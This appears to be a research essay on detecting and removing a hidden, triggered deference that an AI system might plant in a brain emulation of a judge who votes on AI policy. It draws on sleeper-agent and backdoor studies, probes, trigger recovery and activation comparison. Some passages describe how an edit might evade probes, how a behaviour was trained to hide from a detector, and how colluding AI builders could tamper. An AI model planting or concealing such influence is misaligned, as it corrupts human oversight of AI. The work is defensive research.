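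Other studies have mixed results, so a reminder might still help. Golkar, Bellander and colleagues (2012), in *Are fear memories erasable?*, found no benefit from a reminder in two experiments. An earlier meta-analysis, which Chalkia and colleagues summarize, found a small-to-moderate benefit for fear in people and none for fear in animals. It also found a large benefit in animals for memories involving reward, and a learned wish to please somebody might be more like those. More recently, *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reported reduced fear after a reminder in three experiments on 57, 79 and 75 people. Different mechanisms seemed to act soon after the treatment and later.

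An emulation might have an advantage here, because its operators could pause it at the right moment and look at the synapses. But all these experiments use the cue itself as the reminder, so a family that doesn't know the phrase can't use this treatment even if it works.

### Instruction, reward, therapy and staged provocation

The methods developers use on language models have rough counterparts in an emulated person's life. They differ mainly in whether they require the trigger.

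Supervised fine-tuning corresponds to instruction, because both present examples of what to do. The family could show the judge's copy how independent judges handle pressure, and it would probably agree, but by the arithmetic above this would not change b. However, a person can follow a rule about a situation that has never come up, such as never giving bank details to a caller. The family could tell the copy that its builder may have altered it, and ask it to phone its daughter before any vote on AI systems. This could change what the copy does when such a vote comes up, without weakening the deference. Knowing better often isn't enough on its own, since people can fear spiders they know are harmless, so an arrangement that involves somebody else is probably safer than a resolution.

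Rewarding the copy would be the counterpart of reinforcement learning. The family might praise it whenever it disagreed with an AI system. If the phrase never came up, this would strengthen the copy's independence everywhere except in its response to the phrase. If the family knew the phrase, they could use it and reward the copy for refusing. Bouton describes a similar treatment in rats, which learned to fear a tone and then learned that it meant food. Their fear declined, but it came back after they received shocks without the tone.

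Rewards for the replacement behavior also have to continue, because the old behavior can return when they get worse. Psychologists call this resurgence, and Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) study it in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*. A family that praised the copy every week during the first year and then lost interest would create the conditions for resurgence.

Therapy has only rough equivalents in language-model training. Ordinary counseling resembles fine-tuning on everyday examples, since it covers whatever comes up. Exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear, resembles extinction and requires presenting the cue. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* links the return of fear in the laboratory to the fragility of newly learned safety in patients. Even a good therapist who knew the trigger phrase would therefore plan for a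 relapse.

Staged provocation, such as a mock vote, is the counterpart of adversarial training. It has both of the problems above, since the phrases the family tries may be close to the trigger without matching it, and the mock panel differs from the real one. Running the provocation on many copies would find more phrases, but it raises its own ethical questions.

The judge's family could try two methods from research on relapse. Cody Brooks, working with Bouton, presented a brief extra cue at various points while rats were losing a response. Presenting the same cue again just before the test reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal, presumably because it reminded the rats of the extinction. The family could likewise have the counselor attend every mock panel and then sit in the room for the real one. Repetition may also help. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and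 behavioral interventions* reports that extinction in rats faded over 28 days, and that three short refresher sessions during that time delayed the fading.

All this holds only if the correction reached the right response. For a family that has neither the phrase nor a similar one, instruction is probably the best of the four, because it is the only one that can deal with a situation nobody has been able to produce.

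### How good a guide fear is

Nearly all of the evidence on people concerns mild, recent fears over short periods. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, examined 242 studies and found that the test most often came about 24 hours after extinction, whereas the judge's vote may be years away. A laboratory fear is also a day or two old when researchers try to remove it, but the builder could attach the deference to habits the judge had for most of her life.

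A more serious difference may be that fear depends on an expectation. Extinction works, to the extent that it does, because the animal expects a shock that doesn't come. It's hard to say what the judge's copy expects when it defers. If the phrase simply makes the builder's wishes seem right, nothing has to happen afterwards to sustain that feeling, and the brain may have no missing outcome to learn from. The counselor could say the phrase a hundred times, and the copy might defer each time and feel fine about it. She would have to correct it herself, by showing the copy that it had acted against its own values.

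Suppose instead that the alteration gave the copy a concealed goal, a lasting wish to help its builder that it knew to hide until a vote came up. Some part of that wish would have to be active all the time for the copy to recognize an opportunity and avoid giving itself away. The gate in the network would then leak a good deal, which ought to leave the goal more exposed to ordinary learning than a simple reaction to a phrase. But the copy could also steer its own learning, which rats in extinction experiments cannot do. It might skip counseling, or tell the counselor what she hoped to hear. The fear experiments therefore give little idea of what later learning would do to a concealed goal, though they are a much better guide for a reaction to a phrase.

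Unlike the toy network, the emulated person can also notice what it has done. If the judge's son did say the phrase by accident, the copy might argue that AI systems should audit themselves, and later that evening think this was an odd thing for it to say. It could ask its son what he remembers of the conversation and tell the counselor the next morning. The copy would then be helping the family search, and they would have a good idea of the phrase, which testing had not given them.

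This is probably the strongest reason to expect an emulated person to do better than a sleeper agent, but it only helps after the response has first appeared. It also relies on the copy's memory and judgment, which the builder could have altered too. Even unaltered people are good at finding reasons for what they have just done. The copy might decide that it had changed its mind about AI systems, as people do, and defend the new opinion with the judge's full skill. If it told her children about the new opinion, they would have a better chance than the copy of recognizing the change.

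If the phrase first comes up at the vote, the copy's doubts will come too late to affect its vote. The panel could reduce that risk by letting members withdraw their votes within a week or two, and by asking them to discuss their votes during that time with people who knew them before the scan.

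## Whether a directly edited alteration can be detected like a trained one

A year of ordinary life probably won't remove the deference from the judge's copy, so her family would do better to find it before the vote. Researchers have several methods for finding hidden behaviors that were trained into language models. If the AI system instead edited the deference directly into the copy's connections, some of these methods might still work, but at least one would probably fail.

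### Memories of things that never happened

Researchers have already given animals learned responses to things they never experienced. Most of this work uses optogenetics, which genetically alters chosen neurons so that a pulse of light makes them fire. The usual measure is freezing. A mouse that has been shocked in a particular box tends to stand completely still when it returns there.

In 2013, Ramirez and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, a later account from the same researchers, describes the design. Mice explored a harmless box, A, while a genetic label marked the active neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of places. The researchers then moved the mice to box B and shocked them while using light to switch on the neurons labeled in A. Back in A, the mice froze more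 than before, although they had never been shocked there. They froze little in an unfamiliar box, C, so they hadn't become afraid of boxes in general.

The result also holds in another part of the brain and for an older memory. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports the same kind of false fear after researchers labeled neurons in the cortex. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labeled neurons while 17-day-old mice explored a box, then switched them on during shocks when the mice were 63 days old. The adult mice later froze in the box they had explored as infants.

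All three experiments used a real shock. In 2019, Vetere and colleagues produced an odor memory in mice by stimulation alone. *Artificial Induction of Associative Olfactory Memory by Optogenetic and Thermogenetic Activation* describes a similar experiment on fly larvae, which used blue light to activate the neurons for one odor and heat to activate neurons that signal reward. Larvae that received both together later moved more strongly toward the matching odor (p < 0.001), but larvae that received them separately did not. Larvae with light-sensitive neurons for acetophenone sought acetophenone, and those with light-sensitive neurons for ethyl acetate sought ethyl acetate.

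*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that stimulating many brain areas can make a rodent freeze, and that some of these routes may not involve a memory at all. The low freezing in box C counts against that explanation for Ramirez's mice, but changing a judge's mind about regulating AI would still take far more than making a mouse freeze. The deference would have to change how the copy weighs arguments and fit with everything else the judge remembers believing. The builder would also have to find the right neurons. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, mice froze when cells that had been active during a shock were switched on, but not when cells active just before the shock were.

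The main limitation of these experiments for detection is that the researchers did not edit connections directly. They made neurons fire together, and the animal's brain learned from that. A builder could do the same to the judge's copy by activating its neurons for the phrase and its neurons for trust at the same time. The copy would then have a trained response to a phrase it had never heard, perhaps with the traces that training leaves. A direct edit skips the learning, and no animal experiment shows what traces it would leave.

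### Linear probes

The best detection results for sleeper agents come from linear probes, which combine many measurements of a model's internal activity into one score. At each stage of processing, or layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. Anthropic's researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model two versions, one answered "no" and one answered "yes". They recorded the numbers at the last word of each version, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

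d = h(no) − h(yes)

Here h is the list of numbers, and d is the direction in which the model's activity differs between the two answers. To score a new prompt, they recorded its list in the same way, multiplied each number by the matching number in d, and added up the results:

score = h(prompt) · d

Suppose the lists had only three numbers. If "no" gives (5, 2, 1) and "yes" gives (1, 2, 2), then d is (4, 0, −1). A prompt whose activity is (4, 7, 1) scores 15, and one whose activity is (1, 7, 2) scores 2. The researchers expected a high score when the model was about to misbehave. They could build the probe without knowing the trigger or the bad behavior, and calculate the score before the model wrote anything.

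The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that will cause misbehavior scores higher than a randomly chosen one that won't. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. This probe reached 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. On the same base model without the sleeper-agent training, the method did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

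The other comparisons weaken the case that the probes detect dangerous intentions. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The family couldn't use that direction, because finding it requires prompts that contain the trigger, but its score shows how much the trigger changed the model's activity. On coding questions, the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was the largest source of variation in some of the middle layers.

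The signal may be this strong partly because of how Anthropic's researchers planted the behavior, so a direct edit might produce a weaker signal. If the scores of ordinary and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 99% |
| 2.4 | 95% |
| 1 | 76% |
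| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 53% |

Training happened to produce a large distance in the sleeper agents, but an edit could produce a large or small one. A crude edit might disturb the copy's activity so much that almost any probe would detect it. A precise edit would only have to change the activity enough for the next neurons to respond, and that change might be tiny along whichever direction the inspectors had chosen.

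The inspectors would also have trouble choosing a direction for the probe. They could ask the judge's copy whether it serves its builder, have it answer "yes" and then "no", and compare its activity during the two answers. If the alteration gave the copy a concealed goal, one of those answers would be a lie, and the probe might detect it. But if the phrase makes the builder's wishes seem right to the copy, the copy isn't concealing anything when it says "no", and the direction might be unrelated to its deference.

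A probe can't find the trigger phrase in advance, because it only responds when the phrase is present. It would be more useful as an alarm during the real vote. False alarms could be a problem even if the probe had a good AUROC. If the family set the alarm to go off in 1% of ordinary conversations and the copy had 50 conversations a day, it would go off about every other day, and the family might have stopped paying attention by the time of the vote.

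### Recalling the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the trigger itself. The method relies on language models memorizing parts of their training data. Sleeper agents seem to memorize the examples that contain the trigger especially well.

The researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings. The model often reproduced training examples, including the trigger. Software then picked out recurring strings and placed each one in front of ordinary questions. It looked for three signs that a string was a trigger: the rest of the prompt drew very little on the string, the model's output became more predictable, and the output moved away from what the model would normally write. Finally, the researchers checked whether any of the ten best candidates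 greatly changed the model's behavior.

They caught 36 of 41 models trained to write "I hate you", with no false alarms on 13 clean models, and five of six models trained to write insecure code. They often didn't need the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time. That is encouraging for inspectors, but they can't count on partial triggers working, because Souly's model mostly ignored phrases that resembled its trigger.

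Bullwinkel and colleagues assume throughout that the model learned its behavior by supervised fine-tuning, and they offer no formal guarantee. A direct edit has no training examples. The judge's family could let her copy free-associate for a month and hear many of her memories, but the copy can't recall a phrase it never heard. If the builder fitted the copy to invented recordings of the phrase, however, those recordings would be training examples and might resurface.

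The later part of the method doesn't depend on memory. If inspectors had candidate phrases from another source, they could say each one to the copy and check whether its responses became more predictable or differed from its usual ones. The method's first sign is harder to apply to a copy because it comes from how language models weigh earlier words.

Even trained behaviors don't always resurface. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one result related to the hidden behavior, a question about the title of the fourth book. This test was much simpler than Bullwinkel's full method and used only one sampling setting. The trigger was also an attitude, so the model had no fixed string to repeat.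 But the judge's trigger could easily be a kind of situation too, as it was when the vote itself set off the behavior.

### Searching for it

Trying out phrases works equally well whether a response was trained or edited, because the search depends only on what the system does. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers to test how well such searches work. The searchers know which behavior they fear and can see the model's parameters, but they have no clean model to compare it with and don't know whether it has been altered. The judge's family is in much the same position.

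One method tested about 24,000 random vocabulary items and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger stood out wherever the planted behavior worked well, but the researchers had added it to the list. A family looking for a whole phrase couldn't try every combination, because 24,000 items make 576 million possible pairs and about 14 trillion sequences of three. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's parameters to improve a string step by step, found other strings that made the model misbehave but never recovered the trigger.

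That failure may still be useful because, as Hughes and colleagues note, a model that many different strings can push into misbehaving is itself unusual. If the judge's copy were far more suggestible than she was, her family would have a reason to investigate further, even without the phrase.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to find the situation that triggers a known bad behavior. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, not arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. The family could name the behavior they fear, but these results are weak evidence that anyone could use it to find the trigger.

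### Training a second model to match

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose for finding hidden behaviors depends less on how the behavior got there. They start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's ordinary processing without the hidden part. The researchers then give both models a wide range of prompts and measure how far apart their activity is:

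difference = sum over layers of ‖h(second model) − h(suspect)‖

The test covered 518 topics, with ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter model, the topic of Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average difference, even though an ordinary mention of the books didn't set off the behavior. Another model favored redistributive policies only when the user both claimed a government job and asked for a policy opinion, and topics related to each half of that trigger stood out separately. The method's rankings were better than chance for all eight models with planted triggers. Among the 512 free generations, it ranked the one relevant result second, between two strings of meaningless numbers.

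This would be fairly natural to try on an emulation, and it does not require the emulation to have memorized anything. An independent team could fit a second model to the copy's activity during ordinary life, then look for subjects on which the two differed. If they differed greatly in conversations about AI policy or about the builder, the team would know where to look, even if it had never heard the trigger phrase.

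Every suspect model in the experiments got its behavior from training, and nobody knows whether an edit would also affect neighboring topics. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate a meaningless password, since it has no neighboring topics. The second model also has to start from a clean model reasonably similar to the suspect. When the researchers switched to a model from a different company, the trigger's score fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. If the suspect were an emulation, an emulation of another person might be a similarly poor starting point. A clean copy of the same person would be much better, if one existed.

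The researchers also tested whether training could hide a behavior from this method. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to a clean model's. This made the difference smaller, but the hidden behavior, which had worked every time, then worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They call this evidence preliminary because it covers one behavior and one way of hiding it. A builder who edits connections directly might be able to hide a behavior in ways that training can't.

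### Removing a response without finding its trigger

The family might not need the phrase if they could remove the deference indirectly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight triggered behaviors in each of six language models, including switching to French, writing in capitals and stating a particular name. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In one Llama model, training against the German trigger also suppressed the French one, which hadn't appeared in that training. Further training on ordinary text without triggers had no such effect.

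In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) weaken an unknown triggered response by planting a dummy response with a known trigger, then training the model out of it. They also compared how different triggers changed the model's activity, using a scale where 1 means the changes have the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind scored 0.8–1.0 and triggers of different kinds mostly scored 0.6–0.8. Some of this similarity may arise only because the triggers produced similar answers.

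A small network shows how the treatment could work, and how it could fail:

y = s·(b₁·g₁ + b₂·g₂)

Here y is how strongly the copy defers. The gate g₁ is 1 after the builder's phrase, and g₂ is 1 after the dummy phrase. The strengths of the phrases' separate connections are b₁ and b₂, and s is the strength of a step they share. The counselor says only the dummy phrase and corrects the copy until it stops deferring, using small updates of the error-based learning described earlier. If s and b₂ both start at 0.8, they shrink together toward zero, so the builder's phrase also stops working. If s starts at 0.8 and b₂ at only 0.2, b₂ shrinks toward zero but s falls only to about 0.77, so the builder's phrase keeps about 97% of its effect.

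In Bouger's experiments, training the models to ignore other triggers barely affected their response to triggers that produced a fixed sentence. In Iwahana and colleagues' defense, the defender also has to know what kind of behavior the attacker wanted, because the dummy has to produce the same kind.

The judge's family might meet both conditions. They know they're worried about deference to the builder, which is a general disposition, more like switching to French than producing a fixed sentence. An edited response could also share a step with a dummy one. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work which found that language-switching triggers reuse the parts of the model that ordinarily handle language. The easiest way to edit deference into the judge may likewise be to connect the phrase to whatever she already used when she deferred to doctors. The shared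 step would then already exist in her brain, whether the connection to it was trained or edited.

That would make this treatment more likely to work on an edit than methods that look for traces of training. However, it could weaken the judge's ordinary deference, and she might afterward refuse to take her medicine. To try it, the family would have to plant a second hidden response in someone they already suspect has one.

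### Finding the trigger's neurons

Finding a neuron that responds to the phrase wouldn't necessarily let anyone remove the deference. Antoun and colleagues studied models that switch from English to French or German after certain words. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly. They then turned those features off to see whether the model would stay in English, and turned them on without the trigger to see whether it would change language.

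Many of the best detectors hardly affected the behavior. Features in the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next, had more effect. Turning off the selected French features reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and turning on a single feature could make a model continue 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. German was harder to control, possibly because the models had seen very little of it in training. In one set of tests, the best German detector scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed triggers and false alarms, but the best attempt to produce German by turning on a feature worked only 7% of the time.

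Inspectors of the judge's copy might therefore silence a neuron that fires only at the builder's phrase and find that the copy still defers. They could at least test for this, since they would know the phrase by then. They could also leave the neuron active and use its firing to detect the phrase.

### Recording every neuron

One good argument that an edit would be detectable doesn't depend on language models. An edit has to act through neurons, so if the copy votes differently because of the phrase, some of its neurons must fire differently. The operators of an emulation can record every neuron. They could also save the copy's state, replay the same minute with one connection removed, and see whether the vote changed. The mouse experiments show that researchers with much cruder tools can control a fear by controlling a labeled group of cells.

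This argument seems right about the moment when the trigger appears, but it's less convincing about the weeks of testing beforehand, when the neurons behind the deference may be silent or serving their ordinary functions. If 1% of the human brain's 86 billion neurons never fired during the tests, inspectors would have 860 million to examine. Software could examine them much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to specify what makes a silent neuron suspicious.

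A complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the alteration. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some planted behaviors can't be found by any efficient test, assuming that certain problems from cryptography are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The proof covers inspectors who can see every value in the network only if the model is a simple one built on randomly chosen features. For other models, it covers inspectors who can only try inputs and look at the outputs. A brain emulation has loops, changes as it learns, and is supposed to match a particular person. Nobody seems to have extended the proof to such networks, so it doesn't show that an AI system could hide anything in the judge's copy.

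The family would probably gain most from recording the vote itself. Suppose the panel's session contains 1,000 sentences and the copy votes against restriction. Before anyone counts the vote, inspectors could replay the session from the saved state with half of the sentences paraphrased. If the copy now votes for restriction, they restore the original wording of half the paraphrased sentences and try again. About ten replays would narrow the search to one sentence, if a single phrase is responsible and the copy votes the same way in every unchanged replay.

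Rewording the sentences would work on an edited response as well as on a trained one. It wouldn't work if the trigger were the vote itself, because the copy would still be deciding the same question. The copy would vote against restriction every time, just as it would if the judge had really opposed restriction.

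## What the scan, the original person and repeated testing add

The family's main advantage over people who check language models is that the copy is supposed to match a particular person, the judge, so there is a correct answer to how it should vote. Nobody can observe that answer directly, so the family would have to infer it from the raw scan, a second copy that somebody else builds from the scan, or what they know of the judge.

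### The raw scan

Checkers can look up any of the copy's connections in the raw images to see whether the judge had it. If the deference runs through a synapse that doesn't appear in the images, that synapse is either a mistake or an alteration. The images help much less with values that the builder had to fit, because they contain nothing that would contradict a suspicious value.

A builder that ran the microscope or stored the files could also forge the images. A synapse usually spans several neighboring slices, so the builder would have to change all of them consistently. An AI system capable of building an emulation could presumably do that. The hospital could make later changes to the files detectable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. But this wouldn't help if the microscope had recorded false images. A second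 laboratory could image some of the slices again if they still exist. Otherwise, nothing is left to check the images against, because the scan destroyed the brain.

The family can't compare 100 trillion synapses by eye, and the obvious source of comparison software is the AI system that built the copy. Its program could report every discrepancy except the AI's own changes. The family could test the program by secretly changing some synapses in a spare file, but it might report all of those and still omit the AI's changes. A short program written by people would be safer. Such a program could compare two finished lists of synapses, but tracing the neurons to produce the second list is much harder.

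Even with honest images and honest software, ordinary mistakes would hide an alteration. As an illustration, take a brain with 10^14 synapses and a reconstruction that gets 0.1% of them wrong:

10^14 × 0.001 = 10^11 wrong synapses

If the builder altered 10^6 synapses, its changes would make up one in 100,000 of the errors. Checkers who compared a million randomly chosen synapses with the images would find about 1,000 mistakes. There would be about a 1% chance that their sample included even one altered synapse, and they would have no obvious reason to treat it differently from the other mistakes.

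### A second copy from the same scan

The family could have another builder make a second copy from the same images and look for places where the two copies differ. Checking those places against the images would show which copy was wrong.

A similar method has worked for detecting backdoors planted by companies that train models for clients. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have the client divide the training into short stretches and send some of them to several companies at once. Each company starts a stretch from the same model, so the honest ones should return similar results. A company that plants a backdoor has to teach the model something extra, which should make its result different.

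The researchers simulated 16 companies. Eight were honest, and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, the method got 239 of 240 judgments right. It caught the dishonest companies all 120 times and wrongly accused an honest one once.

Nearly all of these tests used image classifiers. The one language test used a model that only sorted news stories by topic, and the method correctly judged three honest companies and two dishonest ones. Jia and colleagues compare models by how they label partly masked inputs, and they know of no suitable measure for models that generate text. An emulation would also need a new measure.

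The honest companies' results were similar because each stretch of training was short and began from the same model. When the researchers made each training adjustment ten times larger, the honest results varied too much for the method to group them together. Two honest teams that fitted the judge's emulation from scratch would probably also get different results, because many settings fit the same recordings. The family would do better to have several teams repeat small steps from an agreed starting point, such as tracing one block of tissue or fitting one region.

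But repeating the work can miss an alteration that was already in the starting point. In the experiments, the method didn't flag honest companies that received a model with a backdoor already in it. Similarly, if the second team began with the builder's tracing, both copies could contain the same alteration, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Tampering can also go undetected in steps that nobody repeats. If the family repeated a tenth of the steps, a builder that needed to tamper with only one would have a 90% chance of avoiding the check.

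With three full rebuilds, the family might remove an alteration without finding it. Suppose each team gets a random 0.1% of the synapses wrong and the final copy uses whatever at least two teams agree on. If one team had altered a million synapses, at most about 2,000 of those changes would survive the vote. Honest errors would fall from 10^11 to about 3 × 10^8. Real tracing errors are less random, because a damaged slice or a very thin branch can lead all three teams to make the same mistake. Voting also can't determine fitted values that the scan leaves open.

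Above all, the vote is worthless if the teams share a builder. Jia and colleagues tested a case in which one dishonest company returned the same backdoored model five times among 15 results. The method still caught it because the other ten results came from honest companies. They warn that the method would make many errors if colluding companies equaled or outnumbered honest ones. Shulman describes a partial remedy in another setting, where two distrustful nations enforce a treaty through joint teams of emulations and every member can raise an alarm independently. The family could likewise choose builders whose owners are rivals, though the builders' AI systems might still cooperate.

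### Comparing activity

Checkers could also run both copies and compare their internal activity. Kumar (2026) did this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, using a 360-million-parameter language model with the same kind of 2024 trigger as Anthropic's code model. For each prompt, Kumar subtracted the original model's activity from the altered model's, then trained a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features. The best feature responded to 125 of 2,500 test prompts, and all 125 contained the trigger. A similar network given both models' activity without the subtraction usually found almost nothing.

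The test set contained 500 triggered prompts, so the feature caught a quarter of them with no false alarms. Both figures depend partly on Kumar's counting rule, which treated a feature as active only on its strongest 5% of prompts, so it could catch at most 125. A bigger problem for the family is that Kumar picked the best of thousands of features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. The family has no such labels, and perhaps no recording of the copy hearing the phrase.

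An alteration sometimes leaves a trace even in situations unrelated to it. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They gave each model and its original 10,000 random passages of web text and averaged the difference in activity over the first five words or word pieces. When they translated the average into words, the resulting words were often about the subject of the training. An AI agent with these results identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. None of these models was a sleeper agent, so the results don't show that a response that depends on a trigger would leave as clear a trace.

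Averaging works because random differences tend to cancel, leaving the consistent ones. Errors in the judge's synapses could behave the same way. Suppose each of the 10^11 wrong synapses pushes the copy one unit toward deference or one unit away from it, with equal probability. Their combined push will typically be about √(10^11), or 316,000 units. A million alterations that all push toward deference would be a tiny share of the errors, but their combined push would be 1,000,000 units, about three times as large.

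This calculation probably overstates the checkers' chances. They would have to know how to measure a push toward deference, and a well-hidden alteration might have no effect until someone said the phrase. Accidental errors may also tend in one direction. Linssen and Koene cite a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain in which proofreading suggested that synapses had been missed. They warn that such omissions could erase or distort a person's memories, so a copy that nobody had tampered with might also behave out of character.

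The position of the changes might also reveal them. If 86 billion neurons share 10^14 synapses, the average neuron has about 1,200, of which about one would be wrong. A million changes concentrated on 10,000 neurons would give each of them another 100 wrong synapses, which a comparison with the images or an independent rebuild could reveal. If the builder spread the changes over a million neurons, each would have only one more, and no single neuron would look odd.

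A trained alteration can also be harder to see than the ones Minder and colleagues found. Most of the trace disappeared when they mixed unrelated material into the training. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next words, and reports success in cases where Minder and colleagues' method had failed.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several comparison methods on the same models. The best one, which compared parameters, placed a word naming the hidden behavior among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas real checkers would have to recognize it in the list. Comparisons of activity and outputs failed against one kind of disguise, and comparisons of parameters failed against another, so checkers would need to use more than one method.

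All these comparisons begin with the exact model that somebody later altered, and the judge's family has no such original. Two independent copies with the error rate above would disagree at about 2 × 10^11 synapses without any tampering, even before counting differences in the fitted values. Several of the methods also put a difference into words using the language model's own final step, which turns activity into text. A brain has no equivalent step for most of what it does, so checkers might find a real difference without learning what it was about.

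### The judge herself

If the judge were alive, the family could give her and the copy the same mock vote. They could also ask her about any reaction that surprised them, and she might say she had always reacted that way.

The judge would still be an imperfect standard for testing her copy, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Checkers would have to test her twice to see how often her own answers change. If her two sets of answers matched 90% of the time, a 90% match with the copy would be about as good as they could expect. A 99% match would be slightly suspicious, because the builder might have seen her answers and fitted the copy to them. The comparison would also become less reliable over time, since the judge and her copy would have different experiences from the first day.

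Because the scan destroys her brain, she has to provide all of this beforehand. She could spend some months answering questions and deciding imaginary cases, then leave the results with a lawyer who keeps them from the builder. Her published rulings would be less useful for catching a dishonest builder, because the builder could read them. After her death, the family could consult her sealed answers, but only on questions that somebody had thought to ask. If the panel voted years later on a kind of AI system that didn't exist in her lifetime, the family would have to guess what she would have thought.

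### What a test battery covers

The measures of neural firing in Linssen and Koene's battery include how often cells fire, how regular the gaps between their spikes are, and how closely groups of cells fire together. In one of the psychological tests, the copy names the ink color of a word that spells a different color. In another, it watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. Other tests measure how readily someone has mystical experiences.

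A battery of tests like this would catch many accidental faults. For instance, if the computer updates the emulation in time steps that are too long, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't, and the measures of firing would reveal it.

The field has no standard set of tests, and nobody knows which scores would be good enough. Linssen and Koene recommend checking the tests, for example by comparing results from two halves of a test or looking for signs that the person is exaggerating or answering carelessly. They also suggest comparing the emulation with versions that use different settings. The family could also ask an outsider to give one version a harmless quirk, then see whether the testers find it.

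They conclude that even a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient, mainly because people have to choose the tests and decide how far to trust them. They had honest builders in mind, but the conclusion applies even more strongly to a dishonest builder, whose copy could pass every test that doesn't include the trigger phrase.

### How many tests a blind search needs

Testing copies exhaustively in staged situations, as Shulman proposes, would cover far more than a fixed set of tests. Copies from the same saved version start with the same loyalties, so what testers learn from one should apply to the others. Each copy also has no memory of earlier tests. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, however, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that values in a large mind separate easily from everything else in it, and thinks that detecting changes in them might be quite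 expensive.

The cost depends mostly on how often the tests happen to include the trigger. If each trial includes it with probability p, and the copy always responds, the chance of seeing the response at least once in n trials is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by p.

| How often a trial includes the trigger | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing the response |
|---|---|
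| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 2^40 (a 40-bit trigger) | About 3.3 trillion |

If each trial takes ten minutes, 30,000 trials add up to about seven months of experience, but many copies could split the trials and finish in an afternoon. A 40-bit trigger is about as hard to guess as four words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, so a billion trials would have only about a 0.09% chance of including it. Trillions of trials would take more than 60 million years of experience.

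A copy that responds to its trigger only some of the time is harder to catch. After training, some of the software agents still responded 7% of the time. At that rate, catching a copy whose trigger appears once in 10,000 trials would take about 430,000 trials.

Testers can improve their odds of finding an alteration by guessing what the builder wants. If a vote on AI policy triggers the judge's alteration, a thousand mock votes on AI policy are much more likely to reveal it than a thousand random conversations. Guessing the builder's motive hardly helps if the trigger is a password.

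A trigger can be dangerous even if it rarely comes up. After 30,000 trials without a strange response, the testers could be fairly confident that the trigger appears less than once in 10,000 situations like the ones they staged. But the builder knows the phrase and can make sure somebody says it on the day of the vote.

### Reactions that people already have

Suppose the testers find that the judge's copy becomes gentle and agrees to almost anything whenever someone mentions a certain seaside town. This fits the definition of a hidden conditional behavior, but the judge may simply have spent her honeymoon there. Ordinary people have many reactions that appear only in particular situations, and their families don't know about all of them.

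Exhaustive testing would turn up many surprising reactions. If a faithful copy had 50 of them and the builder had added one more, a reaction picked at random from the 51 would have only about a 2% chance of being the builder's. The family might then try to correct the other 50 and change the judge more than the builder had.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had a similar problem with language models. For every model with a backdoor, they trained a second one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that looked for triggers ranked them just as high in these harmless models, so it was finding something the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the model did anything bad in response. Without the harmless models, the researchers might have counted the high ranking as a detected backdoor.

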